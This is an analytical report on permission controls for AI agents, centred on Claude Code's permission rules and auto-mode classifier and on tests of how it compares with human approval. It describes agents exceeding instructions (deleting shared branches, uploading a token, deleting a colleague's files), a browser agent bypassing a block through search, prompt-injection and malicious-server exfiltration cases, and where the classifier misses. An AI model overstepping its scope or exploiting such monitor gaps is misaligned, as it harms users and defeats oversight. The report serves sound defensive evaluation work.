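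A second part of the system tracks the data that an agent actually reads. The session's sensitivity level starts low and rises to match the most sensitive item read so far. In one example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, queries salary data, and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The software blocks the upload and ends the session. This looks much more practical, since the agent could have uploaded its results if it had not queried the salary data.

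According to the catalogue's own labels, though, the first check would have refused this session before it began, because the session combines a Confidential database tool with an outbound one. It would also have refused the researchers' example of a harmless session, in which an agent queries a product database and posts a summary to Slack. To benefit from following the data, an organisation would have to relax the first check, and Schneider and colleagues don't test that arrangement. They show the second part only in three worked examples.

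The labels also have to be accurate. The catalogue labels the tool for running commands as keeping data inside the organisation, which is true only if a sandbox blocks its network connections.

Other studies also provide little evidence on rules for sequences of tool calls. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports correct decisions in all 20 of its scenarios, eight of which involve several calls. Its developers designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they say the result shows only that the software applies the rules as written.

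### What each kind of rule requires

The proxy, ToolFence and the rules for combinations need different preparation and fail in different places.

| | Proxy with roles and tags | ToolFence | Rules for combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody must write beforehand | A tag for every tool and a list of areas for every role | Reviewed definitions of every tool, with its effects and sensitive parameters; a model writes the rules for each task | A policy for every tool, and labels for the data if the software is to follow it |
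| Legitimate work lost in tests | No permitted call refused; task success rose for one model and fell for another | 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points fewer tasks completed with Qwen3-max | Not measured on real tasks; 42.5% or 79.2% of policy pairs refused |
| What it takes for granted | A safe signing key, an honest registry and no handover to a more powerful agent | An honest request, trustworthy tool definitions and a sound reviewing model | Correct labels, and tools that do no more than their labels state |

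The proxy is the easiest to adopt but the least precise. An administrator can tag a few hundred tools in a reasonable time, and the tags don't depend on the task. With ToolFence, people write less for each task because a model writes the rules, but this brings a model back into the decision, and its mistakes end up in the permissions. The rules for combinations take the most work, since an organisation has to agree on how sensitive everything is. Schneider and colleagues want each tool's developers to write its policy because they know the tool best. But developers also have an interest in permissive rules, so a central security team would set the limits.

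MCP supplies little of this information. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that the protocol has no field for a server to declare how sensitive the data it handles may be. An organisation that connects to a third party's server therefore has to write its own tags and labels.

The three kinds of rule can be combined. For example, a payments agent could see only payments tools, pay only the recipient its user named, and lose access to outbound tools once it had read the payroll. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules can refer to the agent's role, the tool, the values in a call, the target address and the history of the session, which would be enough to write all three. The paper reports no test results, so it is unclear how much legitimate work an agent could still do under the combined rules.

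### Agents that use browsers and screens

All of these rules need tools with a clear meaning, which many agents don't have. An agent that operates a browser or desktop like a person uses tools for clicking, typing and scrolling. A call to send_money contains a recipient, but a click contains only a position on the screen, and the same position may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that writing policies for clicks and keystrokes makes no sense.

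Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) show in *ceLLMate* how easily such a rule fails. They stopped a browser agent from going directly to Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

Their remedy is to apply the rules to the requests the browser sends to websites. No matter how an agent presses the order button on Amazon, the browser has to send a request to the address that places orders. A file called an agent sitemap translates such requests into named actions, such as ViewCart and PlaceOrder. A policy can then permit PlaceOrder only if the total is at most $50. It should also permit only one order, since the agent could otherwise place two for $49 each.

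A model picks the policies that fit the user's request, without seeing any web pages, and the user confirms them. On 209 tasks for shopping, travel and software sites, the three models tested chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time. They did worse when they also had to fill in values such as a price limit, with 81% to 97% correct on the shopping tasks. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart.

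To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that imitated an agent fully controlled by an attacker. The scripts tried, for example, to delete GitLab projects or create access tokens, while the policy permitted only reading and writing issues. The browser extension stopped all 12. Every attack needed an action that the policy forbade, so this result, like Uppala's result of zero, mainly confirms that the software works. The researchers acknowledge that an agent with permission to comment could still put harmful content in a comment.

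The bigger obstacle is that somebody has to write a sitemap for every website and update it when the site changes. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab actions and expect developers to write the sitemaps for their own websites, much as they already write documentation for other programmers. The method also doesn't cover WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. And it assumes that the agent stays within web pages, so it doesn't work for an agent that operates a whole desktop.

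Properly defined tools would help only if these agents used them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents could work through either the screen or MCP tools, and even strong models called the tools in only 36.3% of tasks. If an organisation puts careful rules on its MCP tools but leaves screen use unrestricted, the agent may bypass the rules unintentionally.

Zhu and Wang try to control every route by which an agent can cause a given effect, whether through the screen, the command line, a programming interface, a script or an MCP server. Their system keeps a register of these routes, which lists 60 for 12 kinds of effect. It applies the same policy to all of them, but an approval is valid for only one. If an agent gets approval to share a code repository through a dialogue box and then tries to do it with a command, the system cancels the approval and checks the command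 afresh, because the command's default settings may be different. It also checks again just before the change takes effect, in case the repository's name now points to something else. Zhu and Wang deliberately introduced 24 faults into the register's coverage, and their checks found all of them. The guarantees apply only to registered routes, though, and the system can't discover unregistered ones.

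## How Claude Code decides which actions may run

Most of the systems in these experiments are prototypes, but Anthropic's Claude Code runs on the computers of ordinary developers, who can loosen its permission rules when they get in the way. By mid-2026 many had done so, and Anthropic had begun letting a second model approve most actions instead of the user.

### Permission prompts and saved rules

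In Manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before most actions that could have side effects. The table is based on Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

| Type of action | Does Claude Code ask first? | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Not inside the working folder | Not applicable |
| Shell commands | Yes, except for a built-in set of read-only commands | Permanently, for that repository and command |
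| Changing a file | Yes, with a few exceptions | Until the session ends |
| Fetching a web page | Yes, except from some documentation sites | Permanently, for that repository and site |
| Searching the web | Yes | Permanently, for that repository |

When the agent proposes a command such as `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can refuse it, approve it once, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing commands that begin with those words. Users can also write rules by hand, with an asterisk standing for any text. For git, the program that tracks versions of code, `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that display the history, while `Bash(git *)` allows every git command, including those that discard work. (Bash is a common shell, a program that executes typed commands.) If a command joins several others, each part needs permission, so an unapproved command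 can't run by being joined to an approved one.

Saving approved commands can expose credentials. A command that opens a database may contain the password, and the saved rule then contains it too. In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported finding such credentials in public GitHub repositories. It examined 104,185 public copies of the settings file and found 1,379 credentials in 1,122 of them, about 1% of the files, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 from older versions of files, shared settings and saved conversations. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked.

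The problem grows as users save more approvals. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a credential, compared with fewer than one in 500 of the smallest files. Security researchers at UpGuard had overlooked the problem when they collected 18,470 of these files to study the permissions in them, and described the files as containing no credentials. According to IT Post, Anthropic's head of Claude Code has said that the company is considering removing credentials from saved rules.

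### How users loosened the rules

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. It is unclear whether these two figures are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; if not, about half did.

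A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypassPermissions mode, which skips nearly all permission prompts but still applies deny rules. Sixty-two percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

In practice, a rule that allows an interpreter permits almost as much as one that allows every command. `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts with "python", and the agent can write the code that the command runs. That code can delete files, send data over the network and start other programs, including ones the user never approved, so the agent can do almost anything the user's account can do. A developer who adds this rule because they are tired of approving small scripts may not realise how much it allows.

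Rules that deny access to particular files apply to Claude Code's own file tools and to the file commands it recognises, but not to a script that opens those files directly. The University of Vermont therefore warns that a control on the file tools doesn't automatically cover programs started from the shell. A user needs the sandbox to cover both.

### The "always allow" test

Permissions for MCP tools can also cover more than the user intended. Muncaster describes a test in which OX Security connected Claude Code to a malicious MCP server. The server first requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested sensitive files, including .env, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and received them without another prompt.

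Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user has granted "always allow". It also described the model's ability to detect malicious content as a best-effort heuristic and not a security boundary.

Anthropic's reply is consistent with its rules, since an allow rule for an MCP tool covers the whole tool, whichever file a call names. But a user who sees a request for one harmless file could easily think that "always allow" refers only to that file. The test used Haiku 3.5, a small model several generations old. A current model might refuse the second request, but the permission would allow it with any model.

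### What happens to an action in auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a middle way between approving every action and skipping the checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users were accepting 93% of permission prompts and that people who approve prompts so often stop paying attention. The company had also logged incidents in which agents deleted shared branches (separate lines of work in a code repository) after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but did more than the user intended.

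In auto mode, a classifier takes over most of the user's decisions. Several checks come before it, and in the Anthropic documentation of November 2026 they run in this order:

1. Claude Code applies the existing permission rules. If one of them matches, it settles the matter.
2. It lets through actions that only read, such as opening a file or searching the code. These tools are on a built-in allowlist.
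3. It lets through edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them with version control.
4. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including other shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the machine.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug and push the change to the team's repository. The agent can read and edit the code without a review, and it can run the tests if the developer has saved a rule for them. The push goes to the classifier.

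Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as those for interpreters, while auto mode is on, because otherwise the classifier would never review the commands that can do the most damage. The classifier also reviews edits to protected folders, even though these folders are inside the project. One of them is .claude, which contains Claude Code's own settings.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the fast filter, so few need the slower second stage. At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by November 2026 the default was Sonnet 5.

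Unlike a permission rule, the classifier is supposed to judge a command by what it would do rather than by its wording. When the agent runs a script it has written, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. It treats a chain of joined commands as one action. This gives some protection where interpreter rules give none, though it depends on the model interpreting the code correctly.

### What the classifier receives

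The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results that tools return.

The classifier isn't shown the agent's messages, because they could persuade it to allow a bad action. For example, the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a server definitely belonged to the user. The classifier isn't shown tool results either, because planted instructions usually arrive through them. A file might contain an instruction to send the contents of .env to a web address "for validation". If the agent follows it, the classifier can block the action without having read the file, because the action would send credentials to an outside address that the user never mentioned.

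This design also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel a job called abc123 that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this loss and tested two alternatives. When it included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. When it removed the user's messages along with the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

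Anthropic has since added some material back to the classifier's input, including CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code also checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. CLAUDE.md is often part of the repository, so if a developer is working on a stranger's code, the classifier may read text that the stranger wrote.

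A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but still passes the result on. To succeed, planted text must therefore get the agent to follow it despite any warning, and lead to an action that the classifier labels safe.

Claude Code makes further checks when an agent delegates work to a subagent (a second agent that the first one starts). The subagent receives its task from the first agent, and this task would look like a user's request to a classifier monitoring only the subagent. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It then checks each of the subagent's actions and reviews its work at the end. If this review finds a problem, Claude Code warns the first agent but still gives it the results.

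### What the classifier blocks

At launch the classifier had more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, in four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting the history of shared code, deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging, installing a lasting way into the machine, changing the agent's own permissions |
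| Crossing a trust boundary | Running code from an outside repository, searching for usable credentials |
| Avoiding review or affecting other people | Releasing software to production, changing shared resources that the agent didn't create |

By default, the classifier trusts only the project's folder and the remote repositories configured for the project when the session started. It treats every other destination, including a company's own storage, as external until somebody adds it to an allowlist, but the allowlist's entries are ordinary prose that the classifier interprets.

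The default rules have changed considerably since launch, and by November 2026 they also covered merging code that no person had approved, disabling tests that protect security, and starting another agent without approvals or a sandbox. At least one rule became looser. In March the classifier blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch, but it now normally allows pushes to any branch of the repository in use, subject to checks on their content. An organisation that wants a person to approve each push has to add an ask rule, but like other command rules, it can miss a push command that is written differently.

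Most blocks are soft, meaning the user can lift them with a specific request. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. An administrator or user can also write standing exceptions. Hard denials have no exceptions and apply even if the user asks for the action. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or credentials outside the trusted environment. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

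Users can also add limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. However, the message may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for firm limits.

### When a person takes over again

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to evade the restriction. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Neither users nor administrators can change these limits.

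This works only if somebody is there to answer. At launch, Claude Code stopped an unattended run when it reached either limit. By November 2026, it let the run continue but still blocked the action. This is more convenient when the blocks are mistakes, but it also lets a misguided agent keep trying other actions.

### The launch results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, which it used to measure the false-positive rate. The second contained 52 real cases in which an agent took or attempted a dangerous action that went beyond its instructions. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

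| | False positives on real tool calls | False negatives on 52 real cases | False negatives on artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reverses about 95% of the fast filter's false alarms, which reduces wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless ones. It also reverses about 11% of the filter's correct alarms on the 52 real cases, so more of the dangerous actions get through.

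The fast filter would be hard to use alone. With a false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 reviewed actions on average. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. People who are constantly interrupted are also likely to go back to bypassing the checks, which leaves them with no classifier to protect them. Anthropic therefore had good reason to accept some additional misses, though a company with sensitive systems might prefer a different balance.

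The 17% estimate is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases when it tuned the fast filter, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new cases.

A miss rate of 17% makes the limit on repeated blocks more important. If attempts were independent, an agent that tried ten dangerous actions would get at least one through about 84% of the time. Most agents will change course when told to, but the limit no longer stops an unattended run if the agent keeps trying.

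### Why most misses concern consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, when a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), the classifier took this as permission to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

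The danger of a command is often clear from the command itself, but whether the user consented to it depends on what they meant by a short and perhaps careless message. A classifier that interprets such messages more strictly will also block more actions that users want, as happened when Anthropic removed all of the user's messages. The company tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

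Under the November 2026 documentation, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough because it leaves out the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user states that it is a standing permission. These rules address the errors found at launch, but the August article on the new default gives no new miss rate for the 52 cases.

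Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise bypass the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It later compared the classifier with people answering permission prompts, and also commissioned outside tests.

### The new default and what administrators can fix

At first, users had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview for Team customers and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual paid plans and the Team plan, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers.

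By November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code, but sessions start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health data. Unattended runs in the newest versions also start in Manual mode. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or a program set up for the purpose approves it.

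Administrators can still impose firm limits through managed settings. The table lists the main ones, drawn from several pages of the Anthropic documentation.

| Managed setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| permissions.deny | Refuses matching actions in every mode, before the classifier is involved |
| disableAutoMode | Makes auto mode unavailable |
| disableBypassPermissionsMode | Prevents users from skipping the permission prompts |
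| allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly | Ignores permission rules that users or projects define |
| allowManagedDomainsOnly | Limits the sandbox's outbound network access to sites that the organisation permits |
| autoMode.classifyAllShell | Suspends allow rules for shell commands in auto mode, so that the classifier reviews nearly all of them |

The last setting is useful because a narrow allow rule can still let through a command with a destructive option that the rule's author didn't foresee. The setting adds a short delay to every command that the rule would have approved immediately.

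Managed settings also prevent extensions from overriding deny rules, unless the organisation decides otherwise. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a type of extension called a mod can approve an action that a deny rule blocks.

Claude reaches some tools through connectors. Since May 2026, Enterprise administrators have been able to use custom roles to control which connectors, and which individual tools on them, each group of employees may use, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

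The classifier's own rules are easier to override. An administrator can add soft blocks, but Claude Code combines everyone's entries, so a developer can add an exception that overrides them. Anthropic says this combination is "not a hard policy boundary" and directs administrators to use hard denials or permissions.deny for actions that must never run. Projects can't supply classifier settings, so a stranger's repository can't add exceptions.

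Administrators can also weaken the classifier by accident. A custom list replaces the built-in rules of the same type unless it includes the entry "$defaults". An administrator who adds one hard denial and forgets this entry removes the built-in rule against sending data outside.

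## Tests of Claude Code's classifier against human approval

Anthropic accepts that auto mode's classifier misses some dangerous actions, but argues for making the mode the default because people who click through permission prompts miss many more. To support this, it ran a study with paid testers, examined real sessions and commissioned attacks from two outside companies. Two academic teams tested the classifier on ambiguous requests and got much worse results.

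### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

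The classifier judged the same commands. People blocked 143 of them (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gap this large can't be due to chance. People also did worse on the commands that the classifier allowed, catching only 6 of 116 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Having them review every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

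Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier or the people blocked in this study. A check that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is useful only alongside a false-positive rate. The closest available rate is the 0.4% from launch, which came from different data. Anthropic also doesn't state how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 89% mostly describes how the classifier handles those commands, however many people took part.

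The planted command also came from outside the agent's own work, which probably made it easier to recognise. In most of the launch misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had wrongly treated the agent's action as approved.

It is unclear how well the testers represent developers. The testers had no project of their own at risk. Developers whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, and they know which folders matter. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, so ordinary developers could do even worse.

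The study therefore gives good evidence that the classifier is better at stopping obvious dangers than people who approve actions out of habit, but it doesn't measure careful review. Simon Willison, the developer who named the lethal trifecta, accepted in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

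### Approval fatigue

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported at launch. This is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. The planted commands are better evidence because approving one was always a mistake.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering one prompt after another, would produce this pattern. But some of the decline may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear.

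In any case, fatigue can account for only part of the failure, since even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. People also reject plans because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. Still, it suggests that users push back when they can judge what they're being asked. They may not be able to judge a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites a user's complaint that Claude Code's permission dialogue scrolled past the explanation needed for an informed decision.

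Approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. People may also choose "don't ask again" mostly out of impatience.

People can do considerably better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions described in plain language. Seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these, taking about eight seconds per decision.

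That result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Over a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants had reason to stay alert, and they saw far fewer than 50 prompts. The seven actions were also less clear-cut. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport, which many people would consider helpful. But the contrast shows that a human catch rate depends heavily on what the prompts look like and how often they are bad.

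Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants stricter. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions itself and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens comparisons with it.

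The content of approval prompts may matter more than their number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares a full log of an agent's actions with a review screen that shows what the pending action would cause, given the agent's earlier actions. People who used the review screen approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

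### Flagged sessions from real use

Experiments with planted commands can't measure how much harm occurs in practice. Anthropic therefore looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 for severity meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

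In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took an action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode the share was 2.4%. The share was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose people ran equal numbers of sessions in the two modes and each mode produced six harmful ones. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic gives neither the number of flagged sessions nor the rate of flagging in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

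Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and anyone who follows that advice will do their riskiest work in Manual mode. This alone could make manual approval look worse. It could also look better if cautious people prefer to approve each action.

Using a model as the grader adds further uncertainty. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgements, or hiding from the grader which mode a session had used. It also doesn't explain whether approving a prompt counted as asking for the action. If approval didn't count, a developer who read a prompt about a production database and knowingly accepted it could be included in the 6.3%. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer in practice, but without those details it adds little to the tester study.

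### Apollo Research's attacks

In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, describes a pilot in which it attacked the classifier. The company inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, and the classifier had to decide whether to block the inserted actions. The company also ran existing collections of test cases and carried out a more dynamic form of red teaming.

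Anthropic received a set of the successful attacks with recommendations, and changed the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. For example, the classifier can now learn whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything there. This distinction mattered in one session inside Anthropic, when the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it.

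Apollo then retested the classifier. Across all the attacks, the false-negative rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the changes, so the results on the attacks Apollo had withheld are better evidence. Of those, the revised classifier caught about half of the ones the original had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the original had caught. The improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind.

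Anthropic doesn't report whether the revised classifier also blocked more harmless actions. It warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real work, because Apollo Research designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted. Apollo says the pilot was mainly meant to develop the testing method, and Apollo's account gives no miss rates.

Apollo's general lessons may remain useful after its numbers are out of date. One is about what counts as a user's authorisation, especially in tasks that run for hours or days without the user present. Another is about how much information to give a monitor, a trade-off Anthropic also faced when it chose the classifier's input.

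### Trajectory Labs' prompt injection tests

Anthropic commissioned a second outside company, Trajectory Labs, which tested models against prompt injection in 72 scenarios that it did not show to Anthropic. In each scenario, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. Every model faced each scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model. The table shows Anthropic's published results, with counts calculated from its percentages.

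| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | None of 720 for any model |
| Claude Code without permission checks | 0.09% on average for recent models |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and its automatic reviewer | 5.83%, or 42 of 720 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and full access | 19.03%, or 137 of 720 |

The zero provides almost no evidence of how well the classifier works. If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted nearly every attack with nothing checking their actions, and the classifier had hardly any dangerous actions to block. Codex's results are better evidence of the value of a second check, since its automatic reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%.

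The tests were repeated, but they covered only 72 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 72 would be compatible with about 4% of attacks working. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. A later Claude model may resist them partly because Anthropic has fixed the weaknesses they exploited. Or attacks tuned to one Claude model may work better on its successors than on a competitor's model, which would make the comparison unfair to Claude.

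Both products used the same browser tools, supplied by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them.

Willison considers prompt injection the more worrying of the two dangers, and asked for more independent confirmation. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (a coding agent from the developers of the Qwen models) on 244 prompt injection cases each. None of the forbidden actions they recorded came from those cases. But the attacks came from a public collection dating from 2024 and were not adapted to these agents.

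### Requests with unclear limits

The classifier performs worst on requests that involve no attacker. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and cleaning up stored files. They varied how specific each request was, how many things it might affect, and whether it concerned a test or production system. In a typical request, the user asks the agent to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" in an environment that also contains similarly named jobs the agent must leave alone.

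An answer key specified what the agents could change. In April 2026, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them exceeded those limits. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a false-negative rate of 81%. Some of the 115 never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't send it every kind of action. The classifier reviewed 91 of the forbidden actions and let 64 (70%) through. It also blocked 22 (32%) of the 69 permitted actions it reviewed.

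The rate is much higher than the 17% at launch because Anthropic used real cases in which an agent had overstepped during ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and left the user's limits unclear. The researchers warn against applying their figure to normal use. With auto mode, the agent finished 42 of the 128 tasks safely and correctly, only slightly more than the 38 it finished when nothing checked its actions.

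The classifier was stricter on production systems but not much more accurate. Its false-negative rate fell from 88% to 75%, while its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. A developer doing legitimate production work would therefore be wrongly blocked much more often, and most forbidden actions would still run.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published results on the same 128 tasks for newer versions of Claude Code and for two other products. They counted only the actions that reached each product's checker.

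| Product | Forbidden actions let through | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Its decisions also varied between runs. In two more runs on the same 24 forbidden actions, it missed 10 and then 16.

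Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 actions the answer key forbade across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's. Such unstated rules probably also explain much of the 81% in the earlier study, since it used the same tasks.

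The lack of an explicit limit in the request is a weak excuse for the classifier, because real users leave such limits out all the time. Anthropic also explained at launch that anything the agent chooses on its own should count as unauthorised. It gave a very similar example of an action to block, in which a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. By that standard, letting the agent delete a colleague's files is a miss.

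Stating the limits helped far more than any other change. The researchers added one sentence to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login component. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its mistaken blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the three agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which won't be true of a busy user's instructions.

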